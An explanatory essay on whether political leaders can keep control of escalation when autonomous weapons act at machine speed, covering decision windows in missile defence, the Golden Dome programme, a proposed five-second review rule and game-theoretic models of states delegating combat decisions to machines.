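# Human control of escalation when weapons decide at machine speed

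## Who decides on force, and what counts as escalation

Human control of escalation is the ability of people, above all political leaders, to choose whether a conflict grows, stays as it is or ends. Armed forces have long had defences that fire faster than a person can judge each shot. They are now developing autonomous weapon systems, meaning weapons that can select and attack targets once activated without further action by a human operator, for much wider use. These weapons raise familiar questions of law and ethics, but also the strategic question of who decides whether a war grows when fighting runs at machine speed, too fast for a person to judge each step.

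On 30 January 2024 the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen that was then attacking ships in the Red Sea, fired a cruise missile that came within a nautical mile of the American destroyer USS Gravely. The ship shot it down with its Phalanx, an automated gun that can find, track and fire on a missile unaided. It is not public whether a sailor approved the firing. In *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, Ziezulewicz (2024) reports that a defence official confirmed the episode but would not explain why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile earlier. American destroyers had shot down previous missiles at eight miles or more, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*.

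Several people had nonetheless made choices. A Houthi crew had launched the missile, someone aboard Gravely had readied the gun, and leaders in Washington had sent the ship to the Red Sea with permission to defend itself. However the gun came to fire, the president, not anyone on the ship, would decide whether the United States should answer with a larger campaign in Yemen or against Iran. A president weighing retaliation would want to know whether Gravely was itself the target, though the gun could fire without that information. The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* (2024) noted that US Central Command, the headquarters for the region, did not specify whether it was.

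### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's role in an attack using a loop of detecting, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person can approve or stop the attack in the time available.

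These are ways of using a weapon, and the same weapon can switch between them. In November 2026 the Turkish company Aselsan tested its ship-mounted gun GÖKDENİZ against a fast, low-flying jet drone. *Aselsan's naval air defense system destroys aerial target in live-fire demo* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that the gun detected and tracked the drone and ranked the threats, and the operator only had to press a button to authorise firing. A human was still in the loop, but only barely. Aselsan says the gun also has a fully autonomous mode, in which it carries out the entire sequence, including firing, against several targets with no operator action.

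In that second mode, the operator is on the loop only if they are watching, have a means of stopping the gun, and have enough time to use it. Otherwise they are out of the loop, even though the console setting is the same. The same operator can supervise the gun properly against a single slow drone but have too little time to stop it when four missiles arrive together.

Someone also has to choose the mode, and that choice can matter politically. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, pointed out that a state could openly switch a weapon to autonomous operation to show an opponent that crossing a stated line would trigger an attack with no further human decision.

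### Firing, fighting a battle, widening a war

Approving a shot is the smallest of three decisions about force. Commanders also decide how to conduct a battle: where to put their forces, what to attack and when to pull back. Political leaders decide whether to start a war, widen it or end it.

The destroyer USS Spruance's 2026 deployment involved all three. The ship shot down twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles, according to *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026). It also led a group of ships in probing manoeuvres near the Strait of Hormuz, which is a matter of conducting a battle. It launched dozens of Tomahawk cruise missiles at Iranian military targets because the United States had gone to war with Iran, a decision made far above any ship's captain.

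Successful decisions about individual interceptions do not settle the largest decision, which is what a war is for. James Jackson recounts in the Center for International Maritime Security's *Iran War Series* that the campaign against Iran began on 28 February with aims unrelated to merchant shipping. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz on 4 March, and reopening it became a purpose of the war. By June, American ships had a near-perfect record of interceptions, but the strait was still closed.

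Leaders set the aims and limits of a war. Commanders turn these into plans and into rules of engagement, a military's orders on when, where and against whom force may be used. Under these rules, a ship's crew might be allowed to shoot at an aircraft closing on the ship but not to attack the airfield it came from. The layers of command exist largely because human attention is limited. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in 2025 that no commander could give orders directly to 10,000 soldiers, so armies divide them into squads, platoons, companies and battalions. This works as long as subordinates can recognise a case the rules don't cover and their superiors have time to answer them.

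Sometimes a crew's tactical decision changes how another state understands their government's intentions, though only governments are supposed to do that. On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes misread a radar contact, taking an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter, and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The US government called it an accident. Iran's leaders treated it as deliberate, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America, according to a paper in The Forge, an Australian defence publication. The two states did not go to war over it, but the grievance has lasted for decades.

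In 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large uncrewed surveillance drone. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike, then cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, over concerns about escalation and proportionality. The United States instead launched cyber attacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries. Trump could change his mind because the United States had not yet retaliated. If an automatic system had fired back at the Iranian battery within seconds, he would have been deciding how to respond after an American strike had already taken place.

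### Escalation and thresholds

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. An army can fire more shells along the same front for weeks without either side thinking that the war has changed, while a single missile on a capital city would change it at once. A threshold is a line whose crossing the parties treat as escalation. A state might cross one by striking another state's territory, killing its soldiers for the first time, or using a nuclear weapon.

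Escalation is often pictured as a ladder, with each rung more violent than the last. Strategists call movement up the ladder vertical escalation. *Back to the Brink*, from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, adds horizontal escalation, in which a conflict spreads to other places or domains, as when the United States turned to cyber-attacks in 2019. The ladder is misleading in one respect, because it implies that escalation is always deliberate.

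It is also hard to know which actions the other side will see as crossing a threshold. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target for purely practical reasons. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. The paper in The Forge explains that Richard Smoke, one of the main Cold War theorists of escalation, thought of it as the breach of limits that both sides recognise. That test is neater, but it would exclude the Bosnian case because only one side thought a limit had been crossed.

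Crossing one threshold can quickly lead to crossing the next. In February 2018 an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace. Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian air defences then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck Syrian military positions near Damascus, until Russia stepped in to calm the situation. The Forge uses this as an example of escalation running out of control. The escalation did not depend on autonomous weapons, since Israeli leaders chose to retaliate and events moved at a pace that people could follow. This may be partly because, as HCSS argues, not losing becomes an aim in itself once a crisis has begun, even where the original stakes were small.

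### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is deliberate when a state knowingly crosses a threshold because it expects to gain. In the First World War, Germany used unrestricted submarine warfare to try to strangle the British economy, which helped bring the United States into the war.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts deliberately but does not expect others to see the act as escalatory. In 1950 United Nations forces drove the North Korean army out of the South and continued into North Korea. American officials considered whether this would bring China into the war and dismissed the idea. China did enter, and the war went on for two more years.

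Accidental escalation starts with an act that nobody in authority intended, but the steps that follow can be deliberate. On 24 August 1940, a small group of German bombers hit London by mistake. The British bombed Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

The distinction matters because threats can deter only deliberate escalation. They cannot deter a government that does not know it is about to escalate, or prevent a navigation error.

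Autonomous weapons make it harder to distinguish inadvertent from accidental escalation. Suppose a commander orders such a weapon to destroy air-defence radars across a wide area, and it destroys one that the enemy relies on to warn of nuclear attack. If the software misidentified the radar, the escalation is accidental. If the radar fitted the commander's description, the weapon worked as designed and the escalation is closer to inadvertent, although the commander never considered that radar. Better software would prevent only the misidentification.

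How much this should worry anyone is disputed. Truly inadvertent wars are rare, and history has few examples of wars that broke out without policymakers' authorisation, according to MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents*. This is a serious objection to arguments that treat each incident as the start of a world war, but it applies less well to the widening of a war already under way, as Korea shows. The historical record also comes almost entirely from conflicts in which people had to order each important use of force, so it is weak evidence about conflicts in which they do not. Still, anyone who fears a war that no leader chose has to explain how leaders would lose control of the decision.

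### Strategic and ethical objections

Most public argument about autonomous weapons concerns the people they might kill. Altmann and Sauer (2017) set out the main objections in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. The legal objections are that a machine cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants or use force proportionately, and that it is unclear who could be held legally responsible when it fails. The ethical objection is that letting an algorithm decide to kill violates human dignity, even if the algorithm performs well.

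The strategic objection is separate, and a better machine does not remove it. Altmann and Sauer note that some advanced defences can automatically fire at the source of an incoming attack. Near a tense border, such a system could correctly locate and hit a launcher that is a lawful target, without hurting any civilians. It would also have struck another state's territory, perhaps without anyone in the capital knowing beforehand. A perfectly accurate and lawful machine could therefore start or widen a war that no leader chose.

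Supporters of autonomous weapons reasonably argue that machines have no fear or survival instinct, so they could hold their fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. That might prevent some accidental escalation, but it does not give leaders a say in the shots that the machines do take.

### From automatic defences to the stability debate

Countries have had air and missile defences with automated modes for attacks too fast for people to handle since at least the 1980s, but have seldom used those modes in combat, Scharre told Rodriguez. In November 2012 Ashton Carter, then US deputy secretary of defense, issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, which the Pentagon last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). One risk it addresses is the "unintended engagement", defined in wording quoted by the Federation of American Scientists as force that damages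 people or objects the operators did not intend to target. That definition fits a malfunction better than it fits a weapon that hits its intended target but crosses an escalation threshold its operators had not noticed.

In a 2015 open letter, AI researchers and roboticists called for a ban on autonomous weapons, and states have been discussing rules at the United Nations in Geneva. Those talks ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which the United States and Russia opposed, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Pentagon is working to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The vocabulary is also unsettled, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't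 Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons with operator-supervised ones.

Altmann and Sauer observed in 2017 that strategic stability had received much less attention than law and ethics. They drew on the Cold War idea of crisis stability, a situation in which neither side gains by striking first or in haste. A weapon undermines crisis stability when it gives leaders more reason to attack before they can collect reliable information and weigh their options. The standard example is the ballistic missile with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. One such missile could destroy several of the enemy's missiles on the ground, so each side had more to gain from firing first and more to fear from waiting. That increased the pressure to launch on warning, in the 10 to 30 minutes before enemy warheads arrived. This pressure can arise without any malfunction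 and with a human in the loop throughout, because the weapons on both sides make delay look dangerous to the leader who decides.

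## How much time a person has to decide

The decision window is the time left for a person to decide after an incoming weapon is detected. It equals the time from detection to impact, minus the time the defenders need to confirm that the radar contact is real and hostile, pass it to whoever controls the defensive weapons, and launch an interceptor and fly it to the target.

A faster weapon shortens the flight but barely shortens the other steps, so the time left to decide shrinks by a larger proportion than the flight time. That time can run out while the weapon is still many kilometres away.

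### A missile coming over the horizon

The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile from a ship's radar until the missile is close. The radar can first detect it at about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the missile in metres. A radar with its antenna 20 metres up can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 km. The missile covers that distance in about 92 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 31 seconds at 900 metres per second.

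Suppose the crew needs 15 seconds to confirm the track and pass it on, and 5 seconds to launch an interceptor that averages 900 metres per second. They want to hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship. These are round numbers for illustration and don't describe any particular ship.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detection to impact | 92 s | 31 s |
| Last 5 km, too close to intercept | −17 s | −6 s |
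| Interceptor's flight | −6 s | −6 s |
| Launch | −5 s | −5 s |
| Confirming and passing on the track | −15 s | −15 s |
| Left for a person | about 50 s | none |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts its flight time by two-thirds but removes the entire decision window. Even the 50 seconds against the slower missile is optimistic, because a crew that wants time for a second shot has to fire the first one earlier. If the missile that came within a nautical mile of USS Gravely was flying at 300 metres per second, it was then about six seconds from the ship, which was probably too late for anyone to still be deciding.

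Warning time depends heavily on the height of the radar. Doubling the height of the mast to 40 metres adds less than 8 km of warning, or about eight seconds against the faster missile. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the same missile from about 235 km, more than four minutes before impact. A navy whose crews have no time to decide may need more radar aircraft as much as it needs more automation, although keeping an aircraft overhead all day is expensive and the enemy can shoot at it.

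### Shorter and longer flights

Some weapons arrive too quickly for a person to usefully judge each defensive shot. Jacqueline Viteznik of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group, gives examples in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*. Trophy, a system mounted on armoured vehicles, defeats rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles in milliseconds. Defences against rockets and mortar bombs fire within seconds of radar detection. People can still decide beforehand whether to switch such systems on.

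Small drones are much slower, but defenders often notice them late. A drone flying at 40 metres per second covers its last 200 metres in five seconds, but a radar that picked it up 10 km away would give more than four minutes' warning. Defenders must still identify it. In January 2024 an attack drone hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) reports that it arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and that nobody fired an interceptor. The paper also describes drones flying over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. The base detected them but could not establish their intent, and no one had the authority to act. Faster decisions would not have solved that problem, since the base had more than two weeks to respond.

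Long-range ballistic missiles leave more time still. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that one would take about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston. Its engines would burn for three to five minutes, then its warhead would coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes and descend in less than a minute. Shorter-range missiles may arrive in ten minutes. People can consult each other in that time, but a leader may have only a few minutes after the warning reaches them, and the warning may be false.

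### Catching a missile as it climbs

A defender who wants to hit the missile while its engines are still burning loses most of those minutes. The appeal of this approach, called boost-phase interception, is that it destroys the missile before it can release decoys along with its warhead. Boost-phase interception is one of the aims of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, which would put interceptors in orbit.

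The physicist Frederick Lamb sets out the timing in *The "Golden Dome"* (2026). A solid-fuel intercontinental missile typically burns for about 170 seconds, but one launched from the nearest Russian base could reach Seattle after burning for only 150 seconds. The defence probably couldn't fire, even automatically, during the first 45 seconds. It would usually need another 30 seconds or more to establish that the rocket was a missile on an attack trajectory. That leaves at most 75 seconds for the interceptor to reach it.

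More time for assessment leaves less time for flight, so each interceptor can cover a smaller area and the defender needs more of them. Lamb calculates that with 30 seconds for assessment and one interceptor for each target, defending the continental United States would take 4,000 interceptors in orbit against a single solid-fuel missile and 40,000 against ten launched together. A government could buy still more interceptors to give people longer to decide, but at these numbers it is unlikely to.

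The trade-off is similar for interceptors on ships or aircraft. The American Physical Society study, which Lamb chaired, found that 30 seconds of decision time would shorten a fast interceptor's reach by about 135 km against North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18. But from some launch sites, the Hwasong-18 could send a warhead to Boston before any safely based interceptor reached it, even with no decision time, so taking people out of the decision would not help. The older, liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for longer, and on some of its trajectories the defender could wait a little before firing and still intercept it.

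Having only these few seconds to decide could raise the risk of escalation. The American Physical Society points out that interceptors based outside China and Russia could in most cases reach a North Korean missile only once it was over Chinese territory. A damaged missile might also drop a live warhead on China, Russia or Canada. Lamb warns that so little decision time makes the system more likely to fire by mistake. A mistaken shot at a Russian or Chinese rocket would be a US attack on another nuclear power, and the president might learn of it only afterwards.

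### What Golden Dome officials have said

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that its command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime. As the threat accelerates, he said, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". A year earlier, Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, said the system must make decisions without human input because of the timelines involved (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

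Guetlein has also presented Golden Dome as a way to give people more time. In a panel discussion transcribed in the Reagan Foundation's *Defending the Homeland* (2025), he said the United States had to give the president "decision space" to avoid having its options restricted. The two positions are compatible because they concern different decisions. Machines might have to choose interceptors within seconds, but if they stopped the attack, the president would be under less pressure to retaliate before knowing who had launched it and why.

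That benefit depends on the shield working, and on leaders trusting it enough to wait. It is also unclear who decides that a threat has "accelerated". Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme and work in the industry, raise this question and ask what happens if an adversary learns what triggers the change. In a crisis, an unusual launch or a burst of false tracks might lead the system's commanders to reduce human involvement when they least understood what was happening.

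The division of labour between people and machines was unsettled when the programme began. According to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025), the Army planned to start by defining what human operators do at each terminal. In his remarks since then, Guetlein describes a sliding scale but doesn't specify which decisions would always stay with a person.

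### Many targets at once

A crew that can comfortably handle one missile may be unable to handle 60. If 60 tracks appear in one minute and each needs 10 seconds of a person's attention, reviewing them all would fully occupy 10 people for that minute, with no time for rest, conversation or a difficult case. If the number of tracks doubles, the work needs 20 people, and a crew of 10 can either give each track five seconds or leave half of them unreviewed.

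Those figures assume that the tracks arrive evenly, which an attacker will try to avoid. If all 60 appear together and the decision window is 50 seconds, ten people can review 50 of them in time and will miss 10. If 120 appear together, they can still review only 50 and will miss 70, seven times as many.

American officials cite the number of weapons they might face as a main reason for automating missile defence. Defense One (2025) obtained slides from a Golden Dome industry briefing that featured an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", and quoted an explanation that AI was necessary because the threat had grown beyond a handful of missiles, or a dozen or so from North Korea or Iran. When a senator asked how many missiles, drones and other attack weapons China has, Guetlein answered that the figures were classified but ranged from several hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the type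 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026).

Adding people helps less than the simple sum suggests, because each decision about which interceptor goes to which missile changes the options for all the others. Ten people making these choices separately could send ten interceptors after the same target. Software is much better suited to coordinating these choices, and insisting on human approval for every pairing would be foolish.

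People can still decide about the attack as a whole. A commander might need only one decision to authorise the defence of a city against everything approaching from a given direction. That works well if everything in the group is hostile, but one of the 60 tracks could be an airliner, so the software would have to pick out the doubtful cases early enough for someone to look at them.

### How quickly people can judge

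People can press a button within a fraction of a second of seeing a light come on, but they need longer to understand what they are looking at. ARI uses a standard three-level account of situational awareness: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. Each level depends on the one before. An operator who has not noticed that an aircraft is climbing is unlikely to work out that it has just taken off from a civilian airport, or that it will soon turn away.

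Some of the most relevant evidence comes from automated cars. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself while the driver attends to something else, and then the driver has to take over. Researchers measure how soon the driver reacts and how much they know about the traffic around them. ARI summarises the findings as showing that drivers need at least about three seconds to build even minimally effective awareness, and that their understanding keeps improving up to about seven seconds, after which the gains diminish.

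Weapons operators may do better or worse than this. An operator who has been watching the screen for an hour starts with more awareness than a driver who has been reading. But the operator has to interpret symbols on a screen, not an ordinary road where nobody is trying to deceive them, and an enemy may be imitating a civilian flight. The operator also has to decide whether to kill someone and whether another government will see the action as an attack. The three and seven seconds are best read as a rough guide to how long people need to get their bearings, before the additional time they need to make a judgement.

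During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft. ARI says the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The operator was nominally in control but did not override the system's mistaken recommendation. It is hard to know how much difference more time would have made, because operators can trust a machine too much even when they have time to question it.

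### The five-second proposal

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would apply by default to attacks on people and on platforms such as vehicles, ships and aircraft. It would exclude defences against incoming munitions, and commanders could waive it when they had an operational need.

Five seconds lies between the three and seven seconds from the driving studies. For an upper limit, ARI cites research in which position updates delayed by about ten seconds made it harder to identify forces in combat. That research concerns out-of-date information, so it does not show that someone with current information would do worse if given ten seconds to study it.

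The proposal is most useful when the software causes the time pressure. In ARI's hypothetical example, an officer on a destroyer receives a recommendation to attack a fast boat approaching an aircraft carrier's group. She has time to read that the system is 94 per cent confident, but not to ask what accounts for the other 6 per cent or whether the radio signal it relied on came from this boat. A boat travelling at 40 knots takes about eight minutes to cover 10 km, so its approach alone does not force an instant decision. She would have less time if it carried anti-ship missiles, because its crew could fire at any moment.

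In a case like that, waiting five seconds would probably do the ship little harm, but it would also be little help to the officer, since checking the source of a radio signal is likely to take minutes. ARI partly accounts for this by describing five seconds as a minimum that commanders can raise when a target is ambiguous or many civilians are nearby. It also says that the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems leave supervisors only a few seconds, which suggests that the rule would be most restrictive when these systems engage crewed aircraft. Commanders would also be most likely to ask for a waiver in those cases.

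A larger weakness is that the rule guarantees a delay but not anyone's attention. If 12 recommendations arrive together, their five-second delays can all run at once, leaving one operator less than half a second for each. To guarantee five seconds of attention for each recommendation, the rule would have to limit each operator to 12 a minute, or to six a minute for the ten seconds of review assumed earlier.

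Five seconds might be enough time to notice that a target is a friendly aircraft, which might prevent some accidental escalation, but it is too short to ask a superior whether sinking a correctly identified warship would widen the war. The proposal is worth having as a safeguard against instant approval, though it would do little to keep decisions about escalation with political leaders.

### When a faster decision makes a difference

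Removing a person from a decision makes an attack much faster only if that person caused a large part of the delay. Suppose an attack takes an hour from order to impact, including two minutes of human review. Cutting the review shortens the attack by about 3 per cent. If everything else takes only one minute, cutting it reduces the total from three minutes to one.

Long-range strikes usually resemble the hour-long attack. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second takes more than an hour to travel 1,000 km. A hypersonic missile, which can exceed five times the speed of sound (Klare 2023, *Assessing the Dangers*), would cover that distance in about 11 minutes at 1.5 km per second. Klare expects attackers to use hypersonic weapons early in a war, against radars and command centres. These weapons give the defender less time to decide, but the attacker can still take as long as they like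 before launching.

Supply can also matter more than speed. In the Red Sea, American warships shot down hundreds of Houthi drones with interceptors that cost a hundred times as much as their targets, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant. Firing a few seconds sooner would not have given the ships more interceptors. Slow communications also limit the benefit of faster decisions, since a commander whose information about the battle is a minute old gains little by deciding five seconds sooner.

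A laser's light arrives almost instantly, but decision speed matters less than that might suggest, because the laser has to stay on its target for seconds and can engage only one at a time. The important decision is which target to engage first, and that becomes difficult only when there are several.

Cyber conflict is the best example of a fight in which human decisions can be the main delay. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that a person at the "decide" step limits the speed of the whole process, however much AI accelerates the rest. It cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack using it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projected one hour for later in 2026 and one minute by 2028.

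Human approval of every software repair would not be feasible if a person had only one minute to decide. With a day, a person could approve a single repair, though perhaps not thousands. The same article distinguishes reversible actions from irreversible ones, which seems a better guide than speed alone. A defender who automatically repairs an isolated computer can usually undo a mistake, but one who automatically disables a foreign network may not be able to, and the other government may already have responded.

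### Which decisions are too fast for people

A decision exceeds human speed if an alert, competent person would act too late to protect what is under attack, and no practical change to sensors, staffing or weapons would give them enough time. Stopping a grenade or a mortar bomb meets this test. So does stopping a very fast missile first detected by a sensor on a ship's mast, unless the navy can keep a radar in the air. Matching hundreds of interceptors to hundreds of missiles also meets it, although a person may still have time to authorise the defence as a whole.

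Boost-phase interception happens too fast for careful human judgement, but governments choose whether to rely on it. They could try to intercept warheads later, during the 20 to 30 minutes the warheads spend in space, but they would then have to deal with decoys. This choice deserves more scrutiny than most because the interception could take place over another nuclear power.

A person usually has time to decide whether to attack a launcher, ship or headquarters. The decision is harder when a mobile launcher will drive away within minutes or an aircraft may be about to fire. Waiting could mean losing the target or letting the enemy shoot first, and commanders may reasonably consider that too great a risk. But they can weigh this risk against the danger of a wider war, and political leaders can tell them beforehand how much of it to accept.

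A defence has to intercept an incoming missile within seconds, but the government usually has hours or days to decide whether to retaliate. The defence therefore does not need to fire back at the launcher automatically.

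## Why rival states hand decisions to machines

A government with hours to decide whether to retaliate may still hand parts of a war to machines if its commanders fear that a faster-deciding enemy could defeat them before anyone in the capital has made a choice. This pressure comes from what a rival might do, so it can affect even decisions that people have time to make.

### The argument from speed

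Suppose two groups of armed drones meet over the sea and detect each other at the same moment. One group chooses targets and fires within a second. The other sends pictures to an operator, who approves an attack eight seconds later. By then the faster group has had seven seconds to shoot, and its drones have moved. If this happens in every encounter, the slower side may lose even if its operator chooses better targets.

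Altmann and Sauer expect speed to matter most in every domain. Signals take time to travel between a remotely controlled aircraft and its operator, and an enemy can jam or hijack the link. An aircraft that chooses its own targets can operate without the link, and with no pilot aboard, it can turn more tightly than a human body could endure.

Each state that gains this speed gives its rivals a reason to match it. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, calls this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. If both sides automate, neither is faster than the other, but people on both sides have less control over the fighting. Scharre compares this with poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed gas partly because it feared French work on it, and soldiers on both sides suffered without either side gaining much.

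Scharre nonetheless rejects the phrase "arms race", which scholars usually reserve for abnormally fast growth in military spending or forces. He cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 financial year, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. That figure is too old to describe 2026. Spending is also a poor measure of this competition, because a navy can hand a decision to a gun by changing a setting, at almost no cost, and its rivals may never find out.

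### Robert Work's dilemma

In March 2016 Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second most senior civilian, said that the United States would not let a machine decide to kill. It would delegate authority only for "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber and electronic warfare, according to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*. But he added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how to compete.

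American restraint therefore depended partly on what rivals did. Scharre quotes Work asking how the United States should respond if a rival's fully autonomous weapons made faster decisions, even bad ones. Work's later statements were mixed. Breaking Defense (2017) reported his assurance that the United States would not design weapons that decide what to hit. After he left office, he told the Center for Public Integrity that no human could keep up with war at machine speed, "so you've got to delegate to machines".

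Work may not have changed his mind. He could have meant that machines should handle interceptions and cyber defence while people still authorise attacks on crewed ships or another state's territory. But his remark does not set that limit, and the limit is what matters for escalation.

He also worried about machines that only advise commanders. Breaking Defense (2019) reported his example of software in a Chinese command centre that predicts an imminent American attack and recommends striking first. A person would still give the order, so requiring human approval would not remove that danger.

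### Horowitz on speed and uncertainty

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, analysed the competition in a 2019 article, "When Speed Kills". GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* explains that he considered how autonomous weapons may act faster and may leave people with less control over battlefield choices. These effects do not always go together. An underwater drone that spends weeks out of contact is slow, but nobody can call it back. Software that identifies an incoming missile sooner can give a person more time to think.

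Horowitz bases his argument on how little militaries know about these weapons, according to Grauer (2020) in *Article Review 137*. Much of the underlying research is civilian as well as military, so a state cannot easily tell how far its rivals have got. Officers also do not know how well their own weapons will perform. A military therefore has reason to deploy early if it fears a rival's progress, but also to wait if it doubts its own weapons, and an arms race becomes likely if the fear outweighs the doubts. In 2019 Horowitz thought this unlikely in the short term and was less sure about the long term.

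He found a similar tension in a crisis. A state with very fast weapons might see an advantage in striking first, but doubts about whether its weapons would work, and how the other side had programmed its own to respond, might hold it back. This is some comfort, but a military has less reason to hesitate as it gains experience and confidence in its weapons. Grauer also asks in which political systems officers' doubts about a weapon would prevail over civilian leaders' fears of a rival. The answer probably determines how strong the restraint is.

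### Two illustrative games

Suppose two states each choose whether to leave combat decisions to humans or delegate them to machines. The numbers below are hypothetical and represent how much each state values each outcome, with higher numbers better.

| What the states do | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both retain human decisions | 3 each | 4 each |
| Only one delegates | 4 for the delegator, 0 for the other | 3 for the delegator, 0 for the other |
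| Both delegate | 1 each | 1 each |

In the first game, a state does better by delegating, whatever its rival does. If the rival retains human decisions, the state gets 4 by delegating and 3 by retaining them. If the rival delegates, the state gets 1 by delegating and 0 by retaining human decisions. Both states therefore delegate and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had retained human decisions. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise would not solve it, because each state would gain by breaking the promise and no higher authority could enforce it.

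In the second game, mutual restraint is the best outcome for both. A state that delegates alone might win more engagements but also run a greater risk of an accident or an unwanted war, so it gets 3 instead of 4. Each state's best choice now depends on what it expects from the other. If *p* is the probability that the rival retains human decisions:

- retaining is worth 4*p* on average;
- delegating is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1.

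Retaining human control is better when 4*p* is greater than 2*p* + 1, which means *p* is above one half. A state that thinks its rival will probably retain control should do the same.

A state needs more trust than that if being the slower side would be disastrous. If it could lose most of its fleet in an afternoon, for example, being the only side to retain human decisions might be worth −4 instead of 0. Retaining them is then worth 8*p* − 4 and is the better choice only when *p* is above five sixths. Two states that both want restraint could fail to achieve it because each is only 70 per cent sure that the other will retain human decisions.

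That trust is hard to build. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a weapon is. A state that keeps people in every decision in peacetime could still let its weapons decide on their own on the first day of a war, and its rival needs to predict that wartime choice.

The games leave out a lot, including that states choose repeatedly and can delegate some decisions while keeping others. Letting a ship's gun shoot down missiles automatically need not threaten anyone, but letting drones search for targets inside another country does.

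### Which game each camp believes in

People who stress the race mostly reason as if states were in the first game. Altmann and Sauer expect the demand for speed to override restraint, and Work feared that a less scrupulous rival would force America to follow. Those who expect more restraint assume something closer to the second game. Horowitz argues that leaders dislike limiting their own options in a conflict, because they want to control whether it escalates, and that militaries want their weapons to work. He notes that the difficulty of fully validating AI is a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military.

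Horowitz's argument is mainly about nuclear weapons, where leaders are most reluctant to give up control. A general who would never automate a nuclear launch might readily accept an autonomous drone that hunts for artillery.

Militaries have been both cautious and hasty with new technology. Horowitz recalls that leading Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating ones, even though the newer technology was mature, and that this probably hurt their army. Scharre describes a case of haste in the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

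Militaries also accept many accidents. Scharre reports that from 2006 to 2020 accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members, nearly a third of all deaths in the force. A military used to weighing a weapon's value against the occasional crash may underestimate the danger of an accident that another government mistakes for an attack.

Leaders sometimes also want to make it impossible for themselves to back down. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* recounts Horowitz's thought experiment about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the American ships blockading Cuba would automatically fire on any Soviet ship that crossed the line. If Moscow believed this, the choice between war and peace would rest with the Soviet captains. But Moscow might think the Americans were bluffing and send its ships across, and the automatic fire would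 start a war that neither government wanted. It is hard to prove to a rival what the software would do, so this is a poor reason to delegate.

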